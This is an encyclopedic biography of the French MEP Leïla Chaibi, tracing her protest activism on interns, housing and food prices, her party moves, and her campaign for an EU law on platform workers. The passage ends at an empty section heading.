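# Leïla Chaibi: from campaigns for interns and housing to the European Parliament

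## Campaigns on internships, rents and food prices, 2005–2009

Leïla Chaibi, born in Dijon on 5 October 1982, is a French left-wing politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019 and won a second term in 2024. She belongs to La France Insoumise (LFI), the movement that formed around Jean-Luc Mélenchon in 2016. She is best known for a long campaign for a European law to treat people who drive or deliver through a company's app as employees. Before holding office, she spent several years in small Paris protest groups that campaigned first on unpaid internships, then on rents, then on food prices. All three campaigns dealt with *précarité* (precarity), the French term for insecure work or housing, with short contracts, low or no pay and weak legal protection.

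She came to these groups from student politics in Toulouse, where she studied at the Institute of Political Studies and belonged to SUD Étudiant, a left-wing student union. In 2002 she joined the demonstrations that broke out when the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen reached the second round of the presidential election. The following year she took part in the counter-summit that critics of globalisation held against the G8 meeting at Évian. She finished her degree in 2005, moved to Paris and joined Génération précaire ("precarious generation"), a new collective of angry interns.

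### Génération précaire and the interns' strike

French law had almost no rules on internships in 2005. *Sois stage et tais-toi !* (2006), a book by the collective Génération précaire whose title puns on the French for "be good and keep quiet", lists the consequences: no compulsory pay, no right to strike and no paid leave. An employer who paid an intern less than 30 per cent of the minimum wage owed no social contributions, so the intern built up no right to a pension or unemployment benefit. Interns paid above that threshold earned pension rights but still had no unemployment cover. *Generation Praktikum*, by the journalist Krause (2006), reports the interns' own calculation that six months of an intern on 30 per cent of the minimum wage cost a company about €2,000, compared with about €12,000 for a minimum-wage employee on a fixed-term contract.

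Some interns made photocopies and learned nothing, but the collective worried more about those who did an employee's job without an employee's pay. It thought their number was growing. Some firms kept a permanent "intern's post", filled all year round by one intern after another, each of whom spent the last weeks training the next. Interns needed a signed agreement from a school or university, so graduates stayed enrolled on paper. Krause quotes a 26-year-old with a master's degree in performing arts who had signed up for two years of Ukrainian only to remain eligible, and a political science graduate whose employer, a large cosmetics company, advised her to find a university that gave out the papers more easily. Universities had their own reason to go along with this, because students on placement cost nothing to teach but still counted towards staffing and state subsidies, as Eurofound,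 the EU's agency for working conditions, explained in *Students lobby for better work placement conditions* (2006).

The number of people affected can only be guessed. The figure in circulation, 800,000, came from a July 2005 report by the Economic and Social Council, an official advisory body, but people used it to mean different things. The collective took it as the number of interns per year. Eurofound reads the same report as counting students who do at least one placement during their studies, which would make the yearly number a good deal lower. When the deputy Chantal Robin-Rodrigo raised the matter in the National Assembly, she used the figure for people willing to work for nothing because they could not find a job (Robin-Rodrigo (2005), in *Question écrite n° 79617*). The collective's book puts the number of interns filling real jobs at 60,000, an estimate by Jean-Marie Chevalier,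 the economist who wrote its preface. Krause thought figures of this kind hard to check. In its reply to Robin-Rodrigo, the government admitted that the abuse existed.

The collective began in September 2005, when a 32-year-old woman calling herself Cathy, who was about to apply for her ninth internship, posted an online appeal for interns to go on strike. The appeal was partly a joke, as Latil points out in *Génération Précaire*, a sympathetic later account, because people whom labour law did not cover had no right to strike. Within a month of the website's launch, more than 10,000 people had signed a petition there, and many had sent in their own stories. Julien Bayou, another activist, has given a slightly different account of the founding. In the version printed by Vita, an Italian magazine on the non-profit sector, he had the idea of an association after seeing many replies to a single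 forum post. The two accounts are compatible if that post was Cathy's.

From the start, members appeared in public in black clothes and white masks. The first reason was that an intern who complained openly risked both the current placement and the next job. The masks also symbolised interns' anonymity and kept any one member from becoming the face of the movement. Latil acknowledges that the idea was conceived with the press in mind. Génération précaire used about 30 people and 30 masks, whereas older movements brought thousands of people into the street.

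The collective kept its distance from political parties and from any single union. In Paris it worked through nine teams, including ones for law, media and personal testimonies, and settled its main positions by consensus. It chose to fight for one group of people with one problem rather than campaign on precarity in general. This let members who disagreed about politics work together, and it shaped what came later. The collective's usual action was what it called a flash mob, a very brief gathering in a company's offices or a symbolic place, where a strong message mattered more than a large crowd. In December 2005, about 20 interns planted home-made road signs in the Luxembourg Gardens, under the windows of the Senate, and marched round them in single file for as long as the police allowed. One sign adapted a speed limit of 10 to demand a 10 per cent cap on interns in any company.

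The strike took place on 24 November 2005. In the morning, a delegation went to Radio France, a heavy user of interns, to "liberate" some of them. A picnic with mulled wine followed at midday near the Place de la République, so that interns who did not dare walk out could come during their lunch break. Then there was a paper-chase about the law around the Bastille, while another delegation met officials at the employment ministry. The day ended at the Place de la Concorde, where an actor dressed as "Super-Intern", in a red cape and motorcycle goggles, read out a declaration of interns' rights. The declaration called for basic rights in the labour code, a return to the educational purpose of internships, and a limit on their length so that no intern could replace an employee. The actor had to perform the scene five times for reporters who had arrived late, while rain washed the text off its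 wooden board.

The organisers claimed 500 participants in Paris, with further actions in Toulouse, Lyon, Limoges, Angers and elsewhere. In their book, they give a vaguer figure of "several hundred" over the day and concede that only a few dozen remained by evening, when journalists almost outnumbered interns. The strike was tiny relative to the 800,000, however that figure is interpreted. But it received substantial press coverage, and within weeks the collective had met ministers, unions and the main employers' federation, MEDEF.

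The collective wanted interns in both the public and private sectors to be paid at least 30 per cent of the minimum wage, rising with the length of the internship, with full social contributions. That is how Robin-Rodrigo described the demand to the government in November 2005. Eurofound gave the figure as 50 per cent the following August, so the group had either raised its demand or was not always asking for the same thing. The contributions mattered as much as the amount, because the exemption from them left interns without social rights and made them so cheap to employ. The collective also insisted on a law. Ministers and MEDEF preferred a charter of good practice, which the interns rejected because they believed a non-binding text would not stop employers who were already exploiting people.

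The government's answer to Robin-Rodrigo, published in July 2006, is the official record of what the campaign got. The Equal Opportunities Act of 31 March 2006 made payment compulsory for company internships of more than three months. It also required a three-party agreement for every internship, which in practice closed internships to non-students. The government refused to create a legal status for interns, arguing that this would blur the line between a student in training and an employee under an employer's orders. The government got its charter on 26 April 2006. Eurofound lists Génération précaire among the signatories, although the collective had called the idea counterproductive.

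The same act contained the first employment contract, which would have let employers dismiss workers under 26 without giving a reason during their first two years. Mass protests forced the government to withdraw that article within weeks. The internship clauses survived but took effect slowly. Eurofound expected a decree in 2006 setting the payment at €360 a month or more, with companies exempt from social contributions in return. According to Cafébabel's *Exploiting unpaid interns*, firms did not have to pay interns until February 2008, at a minimum of €380, and the rule did not cover the public service, where the foreign ministry alone was offering more than 200 unpaid internships a year.

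By Krause's figures, €360 was roughly 30 per cent of the minimum wage. The interns therefore won about the amount they had first asked for, though only for internships in private companies and only after three months. They lost on contributions, the public sector and legal status. Latil presents the law as the movement's achievement, and the timing partly supports this, since Parliament passed it four months after the strike. But the Economic and Social Council had called for negotiations on interns' pay before the collective existed, and ministers also consulted unions, employers and universities. The interns probably deserve more credit for making the subject urgent than for what the law contained.

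Chaibi's own role is hard to identify, as one would expect in a group that wore masks. The book names her as one of 17 contributors, but the accounts of the strike day do not mention her.

### Jeudi Noir: parties in flats, then squats

Within a year, some of the interns began campaigning on housing too. Landlords wanted tenants with a permanent contract or wealthy parents, and people living from one internship to the next often had neither. In October 2006, Chaibi and other campaigners founded Jeudi Noir ("Black Thursday"), named after the 1929 stock market crash and the day *Particulier à Particulier*, a weekly paper of property advertisements, came out. Bayou told Piriot (2007), in *Es betrifft Hunderttausende*, that the founders had met in Génération précaire, learned a great deal there and wondered what they could do about housing, which they saw as young people's biggest problem after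 finding work.

Jeudi Noir got the idea for its first kind of action from a friend of Bayou's who was looking for a flat. At a viewing of a beautiful, expensive flat, the friend noticed that some of the other visitors had no hope of renting it. Landlords had turned them down so often that they now went to viewings for fun. The group decided to hold parties at such viewings.

Two members, Delli and Domergue (2009), later published instructions in *Fête improvisée dans appart' à louer*. Their example is a studio of nine square metres in the 17th arrondissement of Paris at €470 a month, or about €52 per square metre. The activists first check that the advertisement is genuine, since there are many bogus agencies. One of them then lies to get a viewing. "Leïla", a history student, becomes "Pauline", a computer engineer who earns €2,800 a month after deductions and has home-owning parents to act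 as guarantors. On the day, she and "Manu" go in first, posing as a couple looking for a home, while everyone else waits round the corner. If the preparation has gone well, there are as many journalists waiting as activists. When she phones, they all rush up the stairs with loud music, confetti, plastic glasses and sparkling wine. They drink to the bursting of the property bubble, dance squashed together in the nine square metres, and exclaim over how big, bright and cheap the studio is. Costumes help because they startle the agent, so the activists are less likely to have to push the agent aside. The party lasts from a few minutes to a few hours.

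It is tempting to read this Leïla as Chaibi, but the article gives only a first name, and Chaibi's degree was in politics.

The joke rested on an economic argument. Landlords in France could set rents freely when a new lease began, and young people, who move often, sign new leases more often than their elders. The group therefore argued that the young had paid for ten years of rising property prices. It used the party to illustrate this by reversing the usual roles at a viewing. Instead of competing in silence for the owner to choose them, the applicants took over the room with a camera running. Delli and Domergue openly say that the action works only if the press covers it.

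It got the group a meeting with the housing minister, Jean-Louis Borloo, in early December 2006. By Bayou's account, the meeting was useless. The activists brought a list of proposals, and Borloo told them not to worry, because so much building was under way that supply would overtake demand within five years. Bayou complained that the government's tax breaks for new housing had drawn investment to other regions and done nothing to lower rents, while 150,000 homes stood empty in Paris.

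At the end of the month Jeudi Noir began occupying empty buildings. It took over a former bank in the rue de la Banque, in central Paris, with Macaq, a neighbourhood arts association, and Droit au logement ("right to housing"), an older group that organised badly housed families. They named the building the "Ministry of the Housing Crisis". It had been vacant for three years, but the electricity was still connected. Families, young people and artists moved in, and there was a New Year's Eve party. The occupiers wanted to show, just before the presidential election of 2007, that people could turn an office block into housing in a week. Bayou said that finding beds for the homeless was not the main aim.

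This occupation produced the clearest result of any of the housing actions. *Jeudi Noir does it again… and takes over "the Impasse"* (2008) reports that by April 2008 the city's social housing office had bought the 1,000 square metres to turn them into social housing. Three organisations share the credit for winning this one building. On national policy, Bayou pointed to the work of another group, Les Enfants de Don Quichotte. The government had promised to recognise a right to housing after the group set up tent camps for homeless people, but Bayou doubted that such a right would have any effect while prices kept rising.

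By then about thirty activists had already taken over another building, in the impasse Saint-Claude in the Marais, which its owners had left vacant for more than five years. The residents included a 23-year-old literature student, her husband, who taught Latin and Greek, and their two-year-old child. The activists furnished the building second-hand, planned open days for the neighbours and spoke of "citizen requisition" to avoid the usual image of squatters. The mayor of the arrondissement declared support. The group later squatted in grander places, among them the Place des Vosges and a site near the Élysée Palace. Its stated rule was to leave once an owner produced a real plan for the building. Occupying a building carried far more legal risk than holding a party, and Latil mentions squatters facing trial and owing large sums to owners and their lawyers. *Territoire d'une lutte pour le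 droit au logement à Paris*, a geographical study of a later collective called Réquisitions, traces that group's occupations back to Droit au logement and Jeudi Noir.

Boutillon and Prévot (2012), in *Le collectif Jeudi noir, de nouveaux activistes urbains ?*, studied the group's origins, membership and methods to see whether its activism was new. They tested it against two ideas from French sociology: François Dubet's account of "new social movements", and Jacques Ion's of "emancipated" activists, who commit themselves to a cause without binding themselves to a party or union. They conclude that the novelty probably lay in how closely the group worked with the media. They are more sceptical about its independence from politics. Jeudi Noir stood apart from the parties, but some of its leading figures had connections and experience that could, under certain conditions, bring them jobs in institutions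 or speed up a political career. Karima Delli, who co-wrote the instructions for the flat party, entered the European Parliament for the Greens in 2009, ten years before Chaibi.

### The supermarket picnics

Chaibi is much more visible in the third group, L'Appel et la Pioche, whose name means "the call and the pickaxe" but sounds in French like "the shovel and the pickaxe". The group wanted the state to stop profitable supermarkets from raising food prices, and it protested by holding picnics in their aisles at the end of the month, when people's money had run out. Its message was that everything was going up except wages. At an agreed time, members set up tables in an aisle, took crisps, sweets and fruit from the shelves and invited shoppers to join in. For legal cover, they relied on a generous reading of a French rule that lets customers taste certain products before buying. The picnic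 continued until security guards threw them out or the police came.

Common Dreams' *French left pioneers radical new tactic* (2009) reports that the group had done this four times by late January 2009. It quotes Chaibi, then 26, as saying that "everyone is bored of demonstrations" and that handing out leaflets at a market at six in the morning was "neither effective nor fun". This is the first of these campaigns in which she is quoted explaining the method. As with the masks and the flat parties, a few people staged a funny scene in an unusual place. Vita remarked drily that television cameras always seemed to be there.

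Some on the left disliked the comparison with older forms of protest. *Nouveau militantisme*, an essay in the left-wing journal Contretemps, treats the contrast between cheerful, media-wise "new activists" and dull, humourless trade unionists as a received idea, and uses Jeudi Noir's parties as an example. This is a fair objection to Chaibi's remark, because a strike costs an employer money whether or not anyone films it, while a picnic for a few dozen shoppers does little to a supermarket chain unless the pictures spread.

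Accounts differ on whether she started the group. Lucy Ash's BBC programme *The Picnic Protesters of Paris* says Chaibi invented the picnics because she was fed up with the prices in her local supermarket, and organised them herself. Biographical accounts say she joined L'Appel et la Pioche in 2008. Both can be true, since she may have joined the group and then come up with the picnics it became known for. However, the BBC's summary relies on her own description of the action and does not call her the founder. The safest description is that she was an organiser and public voice of the picnics from 2008, whether or not she founded the group.

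The picnics got attention in France and abroad. Reports from early 2009 record no price concessions from the supermarkets or the state. That year Chaibi joined the newly founded New Anticapitalist Party.

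## Three parties and five elections, 2009–2019

The New Anticapitalist Party (NPA) succeeded the Revolutionary Communist League, a Trotskyist party of about 3,000 members that dissolved itself in February 2009 to make room for people from other traditions. It already had a popular spokesman in Olivier Besancenot, a postman who had won just over 4 per cent of the vote in the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007. According to Jason Stanley's 2012 article on the party's decline, available in the Marxists Internet Archive, the NPA had 9,123 members and 467 local branches at its founding congress. Many members, including Chaibi, came from campaigns rather than parties. She won a place on the executive committee in 2009.

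The NPA's founders firmly opposed working with the Socialist Party, which had governed France on and off since 1981, because they thought its economic policy in office was hardly different from the right's. Bensaïd (2009), a philosopher and one of the founders, told an interviewer that the NPA's biggest possible mistake would be to get close to the Socialists' left wing.

By then the NPA had a competitor. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a former minister for vocational education, had left the Socialists in 2008 and founded the Left Party (Parti de Gauche). It formed a coalition with the Communists, the Left Front, which first stood in the European elections of 2009. The Left Front opposed austerity without calling for revolution, and Stanley considers its platform almost indistinguishable from the NPA's. The two disagreed about governing with the Socialists, with whom the Communists ran a number of local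 councils. The NPA would therefore agree to joint candidates only if the Left Front promised never to govern with the Socialists. The Left Front thought it unreasonable to promise this when nobody could predict the future.

### Leaving the NPA

The NPA held its first congress at Montreuil, just outside Paris, on 11–13 February 2011. By Stanley's account, it had already lost more than a third of its members. Green Left's *France* (2011) describes the four platforms that competed for the votes of 352 delegates. The largest, with 42 per cent, wanted a broadly anti-capitalist party. One Solution Revolution's *A balance sheet of the congress of the New Anticapitalist Party* (2011) identifies it as the platform of the outgoing leadership around Besancenot. Two others were more explicitly revolutionary and took 28 and 4 per cent. The remaining 26 per cent went to members who wanted to negotiate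 with the Left Front and the Greens about running together. The party's own report, in L'Anticapitaliste's *Égypte Révolution et lutte des classes* (2011), records that delegates could not agree on a common appeal either, because they were still divided over the 2012 presidential election, which they left to a vote of the members before the summer.

Chaibi left the party that month, disappointed that it would not work with the rest of the radical left. On 16 February, three days after the congress closed, a headline in the newspaper Libération quoted a statement that the NPA was no longer "what was written on the invitation card".

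L'Anticapitaliste's *Position 3*, the platform of the members who wanted negotiations, makes much the same complaint at length. Its supporters thought they had joined a broad and open party, and now feared it was becoming a protest party for initiates. They blamed the campaigns for the 2009 European and 2010 regional elections, in which the NPA had looked as if it wanted to run alone while left-wing voters wanted unity to get rid of President Sarkozy. This let other parties present themselves as the ones in favour of unity. The NPA lost members and much of its appeal to people active in unions and social movements, and the Left Party moved into the space it had left.

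They proposed a shared candidate for 2012, on a programme that all the groups to the left of the Socialists would draw up as equals. They also ruled out any programme deal with the Socialists and any place in a Socialist-led government. The two sides of the NPA therefore agreed about the Socialist Party, but disagreed about whether to demand a promise on this from the Left Front before talks or to seek its agreement during them.

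Chaibi went further than this text, which said the NPA should not simply rally to the Left Front. Ira and Lantier (2011), in *French New Anti-Capitalist Party's summer school marks new rightward lurch*, name her and Maël Goepfert among several members of the "unitary" wing who joined the Left Front after the congress. They were writing for the World Socialist Web Site, the outlet of a rival Trotskyist current, and add that those who left now held leading positions in the Left Front and could hope for posts in the state. Their only evidence of ambition is the positions themselves. Chaibi did not win public office until eight years later, after three defeats.

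Some members left for other reasons. Ilham Moussaid, who had worn a headscarf as an NPA candidate in the 2010 regional elections, resigned when some members argued that the party should not allow candidates who wore one. According to Green Left, the congress rejected, by two votes, a motion to bar such candidates.

The case for independence was stronger than its opponents' charge of sectarianism suggests. Nathan Rao, replying to Stanley, argued that the Communist Party increasingly survived through its elected officials, who needed Socialist support to keep their seats, so an alliance with the Communists would pull the NPA towards the Socialists even if nobody intended it. Rao also thought that open defiance of the Socialists had helped to sustain the social movements from which the NPA drew its members. He objected to the Left Front's choice of Mélenchon, a former Socialist minister, as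 its presidential candidate without negotiation. Alain Krivine, one of the NPA's historic leaders, denied that the party was isolated. Ira and Lantier quote him as saying "three quarters of the NPA's activities are unitary", which is plausible if he meant strikes and demonstrations rather than elections.

The majority prevailed in June, four months after Chaibi had left. Cabral and Demarcq (2011), in *National Conference of the NPA*, report that 3,100 members voted and 50.4 per cent backed an independent presidential campaign. The candidate was Philippe Poutou, a car worker and trade unionist. In a statement published by International Viewpoint as *Declaration of the National Conference of the NPA on the presidential election* (2011), the conference promised a voice "completely independent of the Socialist Party and its allies". About 40 per cent of the delegates had supported the other line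 on the Left Front, up from about a quarter in February. They now included Fred Borras, who had written the party's report on the congress.

Stanley describes members storming out after opponents of the Left Front had won a leadership vote. But Chaibi left in February over a deadlock, when nobody had won. The majority in June was only about a dozen votes more than half. If the members who had already left had stayed, they might have prevented that majority, although their side would still have been well behind.

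Later election results favoured those who had left the NPA. In the 2012 presidential election, the Left Front's Mélenchon won 11.1 per cent and the NPA's Poutou 1.15 per cent. The Left Front also stayed out of the Socialist government that followed, so the NPA's main fear did not come true at national level. It did come true in local politics, and Chaibi soon had to deal with the consequences.

### From the Left Party to La France Insoumise

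The Left Party made Chaibi a national secretary, a post in its leadership, and she sat on the committee for Mélenchon's 2012 presidential campaign. In June 2012 she stood for the National Assembly as the Left Front candidate in the 10th constituency of Paris, in the south of the city, and came third.

In the 2014 municipal elections she led a list in the 14th arrondissement, this time for the Left Party alone. The Paris Communists had joined the Socialists' lists from the first round, the kind of arrangement the NPA had warned about. Chaibi toured the district in a van, handing out chips to passers-by. The van got plenty of coverage, including a report by the regional television channel France 3 headed with a joke about the "ketchup left". Her list came sixth. Outside politics she worked in local government, at the Paris town hall from 2014 and then for the suburban municipalities of Gennevilliers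 and Stains, on youth projects and community life.

Mélenchon launched LFI in February 2016, ahead of the 2017 presidential election. People joined as individuals by signing up online, rather than through a coalition of parties. Other parties could support Mélenchon but could not help run the movement, whereas the Communists had helped run the Left Front. The Communists supported him for president in 2017 but ran their own candidates for the National Assembly a few weeks later. Chaibi's three parties thus handled alliances differently. The NPA set a condition that its possible partners would not accept, the Left Party built a coalition with the Communists, and LFI invited left-wing voters to join it directly.

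Chaibi was with LFI from the beginning. She co-wrote its programme on housing, which she knew from Jeudi Noir, and jointly led its committee on civil disobedience. In late 2017 the newspaper 20 Minutes reported that LFI was turning to "the Alinsky method", named after Saul Alinsky, a Chicago community organiser who started from residents' own grievances and helped residents put pressure on whoever could resolve them.

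### Nuit Debout

In the spring of 2016, a Socialist government proposed a labour law, known as the El Khomri law after the minister responsible, and large protests followed. Nuit Debout (roughly "up all night") grew out of these protests, with people occupying public squares in the evenings to hold open assemblies. *(Re)politiser l'espace public*, Beauguitte's study of the movement's neighbourhood offshoots in north-eastern Paris, traces the idea to Occupy Wall Street and to the *Indignados*, who had occupied Spanish squares in 2011. The assembly on the Place de la République soon had imitators across France and, more briefly, abroad.

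Biographical accounts call Chaibi one of the initiators of Nuit debout. How much that means depends on which stage of the movement they are describing. ZNetwork's *What is the Nuit Debout* describes a plan for the first night, 31 March, in which people would gather on the square after that day's protest instead of going home. The organisers asked the police for permission to stay from five o'clock until midnight, and arranged speeches and a showing of *Merci Patron!*, a satirical documentary by the journalist François Ruffin about France's richest man. A small group could reasonably claim to have started that evening, and Chaibi may well have been one of them.

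The next night, the crowd came back without being asked, improvised its own speeches and held a general assembly. People then returned every evening for almost a month. These later nights turned a one-night event into a movement, and by ZNetwork's account nobody had planned them. A Marianne headline on 11 April described Chaibi as a lifelong activist "awakened" by Nuit Debout, which suggests the movement affected her at least as much as she shaped it. It is fair to call her "one of the initiators" of the first evening, but "the initiator" would overstate her role.

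### Three defeats and a seat

Chaibi stood in four elections between 2012 and 2019. She also had a formal role in a fifth, the 2012 presidential election, when she worked on Mélenchon's campaign.

| Election | Where she stood | For | Votes | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 legislative | Paris, 10th constituency | Left Front | 4,524 | 11.62% | Third; eliminated |
| 2014 municipal | Paris, 14th arrondissement (head of list) | Left Party | 2,489 | 5.24% | Sixth |
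| 2017 legislative, first round | Paris, 10th constituency | LFI | 5,447 | 14.62% | Second; reached the runoff |
| 2017 legislative, runoff | Paris, 10th constituency | LFI | 12,063 | 39.89% | Defeated |
| 2019 European | All of France (third on the list) | LFI | – | 6.31% (whole list) | Six of 79 seats; elected |

Her best local result was in 2017. She qualified for the runoff with 14.62 per cent of the vote, because the two leading candidates in a constituency go through. Her vote then more than doubled, although about 7,000 fewer people cast a valid vote than in the first round, so she must have drawn in many people who had not chosen LFI a week earlier. She still lost, because each constituency elects a single deputy and her opponent had 60 per cent.

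In the 2019 European election, France voted as one constituency, having used eight regional ones for the previous three. Each party put forward a national list of candidates in a fixed order, and voters chose a list but could not change its order. Lists with at least 5 per cent of the vote shared the seats in proportion to their support, and each party's seats went to its candidates from the top of the list down. Votes for lists below 5 per cent did not count towards the distribution of seats, so LFI won almost 8 per cent of the seats with 6.31 per cent of the vote.

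Manon Aubry headed LFI's list and Chaibi was third. Any list that reached 5 per cent could expect at least four seats, so Chaibi's election depended only on LFI clearing that threshold, which it did by 1.31 points. The list's share of the vote was less than half of what Chaibi had won in the first round in Paris two years before, but it was a share of a national vote that filled 79 seats. Her election therefore reflected her standing inside LFI more than her appeal to voters, who had rejected her each time she ran for a seat in Paris.

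Chaibi had left the NPA because it insisted on running alone. In 2019 she was elected to the European Parliament on an LFI list that had no agreement with the Communists, the Greens or the Socialists, all of whom ran against it. She took her seat on 2 July 2019 and joined the Parliament's radical left group, then called GUE/NGL and now The Left.

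## The campaign for an EU law on platform workers, 2019–2026

In July 2019 Chaibi joined the European Parliament's Committee on Employment and Social Affairs (EMPL), which elected her a vice-chair in January 2022. She spent most of her first term on platform workers, people who get paid work, such as rides or deliveries, through a company's app. The companies generally treat them as self-employed. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that many earn less than the minimum wage, that they have no sick pay or injury insurance, and that they can lose their income overnight if the app shuts them out. Some went to court to show that they were employees, and often won. Spain's Supreme Court, for example, ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees.

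Platform work was already on the EU's agenda when Chaibi arrived in the European Parliament. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, had promised to look for ways to improve platform workers' conditions, but had not said whether that meant a law or what a law would contain.

Chaibi became The Left's shadow rapporteur on the question. One MEP, the rapporteur, leads Parliament's work on a text, and each of the other political groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to negotiate changes to it. No group has a majority, so the rapporteur has to compromise with some of the shadow rapporteurs to get the text passed. This gave Chaibi more influence than she would have had in a simple vote, since her group was one of the smallest in the Parliament.

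### The 2020 draft directive

Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law of this kind, but in 2020 Chaibi published a complete draft in 11 articles, *Proposition de directive relative aux travailleurs des plateformes numériques*, and invited the Commission to take it over. Under the EU treaties, minimum rules on working conditions can only take the form of a directive, which obliges every member state to reach a given result but lets each write its own law to do so.

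Eight people helped her write it. Six were researchers, including the legal scholar Barbara Gomes and the economist Odile Chagny. The other two were Edouard Bernasse, secretary-general of a collective of Paris couriers, and Ludovic Voet of the European Trade Union Confederation.

The draft defined "worker" broadly, as anyone who, for pay, hired out their physical or intellectual labour to a platform to carry out a service the platform organised. This would have covered couriers even if their contracts called them self-employed. The draft defined platforms more narrowly, as companies that organised offline services, such as rides and meal deliveries, and set or strongly influenced the pay and conditions. Member states would have had to ensure that collective agreements, contracts or binding arbitration awards settled these workers' pay, hours, rest, paid leave, dismissal terms, safety, union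 representation and social protection.

Chaibi's draft gave employees' rights directly to everyone who met its definition, so nobody had to establish first whether a given courier was an employee. It had no clause called a presumption of employment, the rule at the centre of the later law. Such a presumption treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is self-employed. The draft's approach was simpler, but a platform could have argued that it sold software to independent businesses and hired nobody's labour, and the draft did not say who would then bear the burden of proof.

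Two articles dealt with algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price or rate work or to punish workers. Chaibi objected that platform workers were directed by an algorithm whose workings they could not see, which exposed them to arbitrary treatment and put their personal data at risk. Article 4 would have required platforms to publish, in plain language, the main parameters used to allocate shifts and jobs, rate work, handle waiting time and set pay, along with the relative weight of each. Article 5 would have required collective bargaining over any data processing used to build ratings and over every planned change to the algorithm.

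Simet and Bacciarelli recount how, in 2020, a Bologna court ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Under Article 4 the riders would have known about the penalty without suing, and their representatives could have used Article 5 to fight it before it took effect.

### The people's lobby

Chaibi also tried to include platform workers in official discussions about them. On 12 December 2019 she co-organised a "forum on alternatives to uberisation" at the Parliament, where dozens of couriers, private-hire drivers and taxi drivers from across Europe spoke to MEPs and Commission officials. "Uberisation" is a French coinage for the spread of Uber's use of self-employed workers. Taxi drivers had their own reason to come, since Uber competed with them.

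She called this a "people's lobby". Registered lobbyists have a brown badge that lets them enter the Parliament whenever they like, but couriers need an invitation, which an MEP can issue. Platform workers are hard to organise because they work alone and rarely belong to a union. At the forums, couriers from different countries discovered they had the same demands. Nicolas Schmit, the commissioner for employment, met the workers at one of these events.

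The third forum took place in Brussels on 8 September 2022. Paulic reports in *Digital platform workers, The Left Group in European Parliament wants to counter* that Chaibi brought it forward to coincide with a demonstration by taxi and private-hire drivers at the EU institutions. By then she had a Commission proposal to defend, and she warned that some MEPs were trying to "empty the directive of its content".

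### How many criteria?

On 30 March 2023, Chaibi testified under oath about the negotiations to a French parliamentary inquiry into Uber's lobbying. The record, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023), is detailed, but it is the account of one negotiator, who was not neutral.

On 16 September 2021, Parliament adopted a report advising the Commission. The rapporteur, Sylvie Brunet, had been elected on President Macron's list and belonged to the liberal group, Renew. According to Chaibi, Brunet's first draft had no presumption of employment, and the other groups added one during negotiations. A few days later the French ambassador to the EU told Chaibi that the Commission was very unlikely to follow this advice.

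The Commission's proposal of December 2021 would presume that someone was an employee if their platform met two of five criteria of control, such as setting the price of the work. The platform could rebut this by proving that the person was self-employed. France had wanted only to reverse the burden of proof. Chaibi objected that each worker would still have to go to court, even if the company then had to supply the evidence.

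The number of criteria required would greatly affect how many people became employees. Chaibi cited the Commission's estimate that 28 million people worked through platforms in the EU. About 5 million would become employees if the law required two criteria, 3 million if it required three, and 2 million if it required four. Danielle Simonnet, the LFI deputy and the inquiry's rapporteur, complained that French officials had used similar figures without being able to explain where they came from. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how much depended on the threshold than of how many people would change status.

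Parliament went further than the Commission. In the position it adopted on 2 February 2023, the presumption applied by default, and the criteria served only to help a platform prove that someone was self-employed. On the evening of the vote, Chaibi explained why to Piero Valmassoi, an activist at a Brussels centre for couriers. She said the Commission's version required somebody to decide whether a platform met two criteria. If the platform decided, it would always say no, and if the worker had to prove it, the presumption would help the worker very little. Platforms could also change their terms to avoid meeting the criteria, she added. The head of Heetch, a French ride-hailing company, had told her that a platform could escape the criterion on prices by setting only a maximum fare.

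The platforms wanted workers to stay self-employed but have more rights. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had argued for this in a February 2021 white paper, *A Better Deal*. The platforms said people chose this work for its autonomy and the freedom to pick their own hours, and that making them all employees would ruin the business. Chaibi answered that Parliament's text would not make them all employees. She said a company that merely connected clients with professionals who set their own prices, such as the medical booking site Doctolib, could easily show that those professionals were independent.

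In a related argument, the French government said that a directive based on employment status did not fit its own model, in which self-employed drivers and couriers could negotiate with platforms under ARPE, a public authority it had set up. Drivers' representatives and the platforms had just agreed on a minimum fare under this model. Workers could gain from such a deal without suing or giving up self-employment, but a minimum fare does not pay drivers for the time between rides or provide paid leave or unemployment insurance. Chaibi regarded the arrangement as a way for platforms to avoid an employer's obligations.

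### Haddad's objections

Chaibi had called several MEPs mouthpieces or "relays" of Uber. The inquiry's chair, Benjamin Haddad, a member of Macron's party, asked whether she had any concrete evidence, or whether these MEPs simply held different views on economics and employment.

Chaibi said she was not accusing anyone of taking money, and she agreed that ideology was central. Her evidence was about the platforms' access to MEPs. When Dennis Radtke, the negotiator for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and a former trade unionist, declined to host the platforms' events, they turned to other EPP members who had never spoken on the subject. These MEPs held meetings on the directive without inviting workers. Their speakers relied mainly on two studies, one paid for by Uber and the other by a lobby group of Uber, Deliveroo and Bolt. This is good evidence that the platforms sought out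 sympathetic MEPs and supplied them with arguments, but it does not show that those MEPs would otherwise have voted differently, as "relay" implies. Haddad also pointed out that the lobbying had failed completely in Parliament, which had just voted for an ambitious text by a large majority.

He also objected to dropping the criteria. The directive was meant to bring national rules closer together, he argued, and without at least a few common criteria, courts in different countries would rule differently. Chaibi replied that she and her allies had first considered a single European status, but that the Nordic countries, where collective agreements govern working conditions, would never have accepted it. Every member state already distinguished employees from the self-employed, she said, and the directive could build on that distinction. She also feared that a list of criteria would make matters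 worse for some workers. A French judge could already reclassify a courier as an employee under national law, but might hesitate if an EU text required several specific signs of control.

Haddad was right that Parliament's version would leave more to national courts. Chaibi's worry was also reasonable, because in December 2022 the Czech presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate, had proposed requiring three or even four criteria. As she understood it, the plan would also let a platform suspend the presumption merely by contesting it. Several countries, including Spain, blocked this compromise, and Chaibi told Valmassoi that her side planned to stall until Spain took over the presidency in July 2023. Haddad said that France no longer supported the suspension but still wanted criteria.

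### The final text

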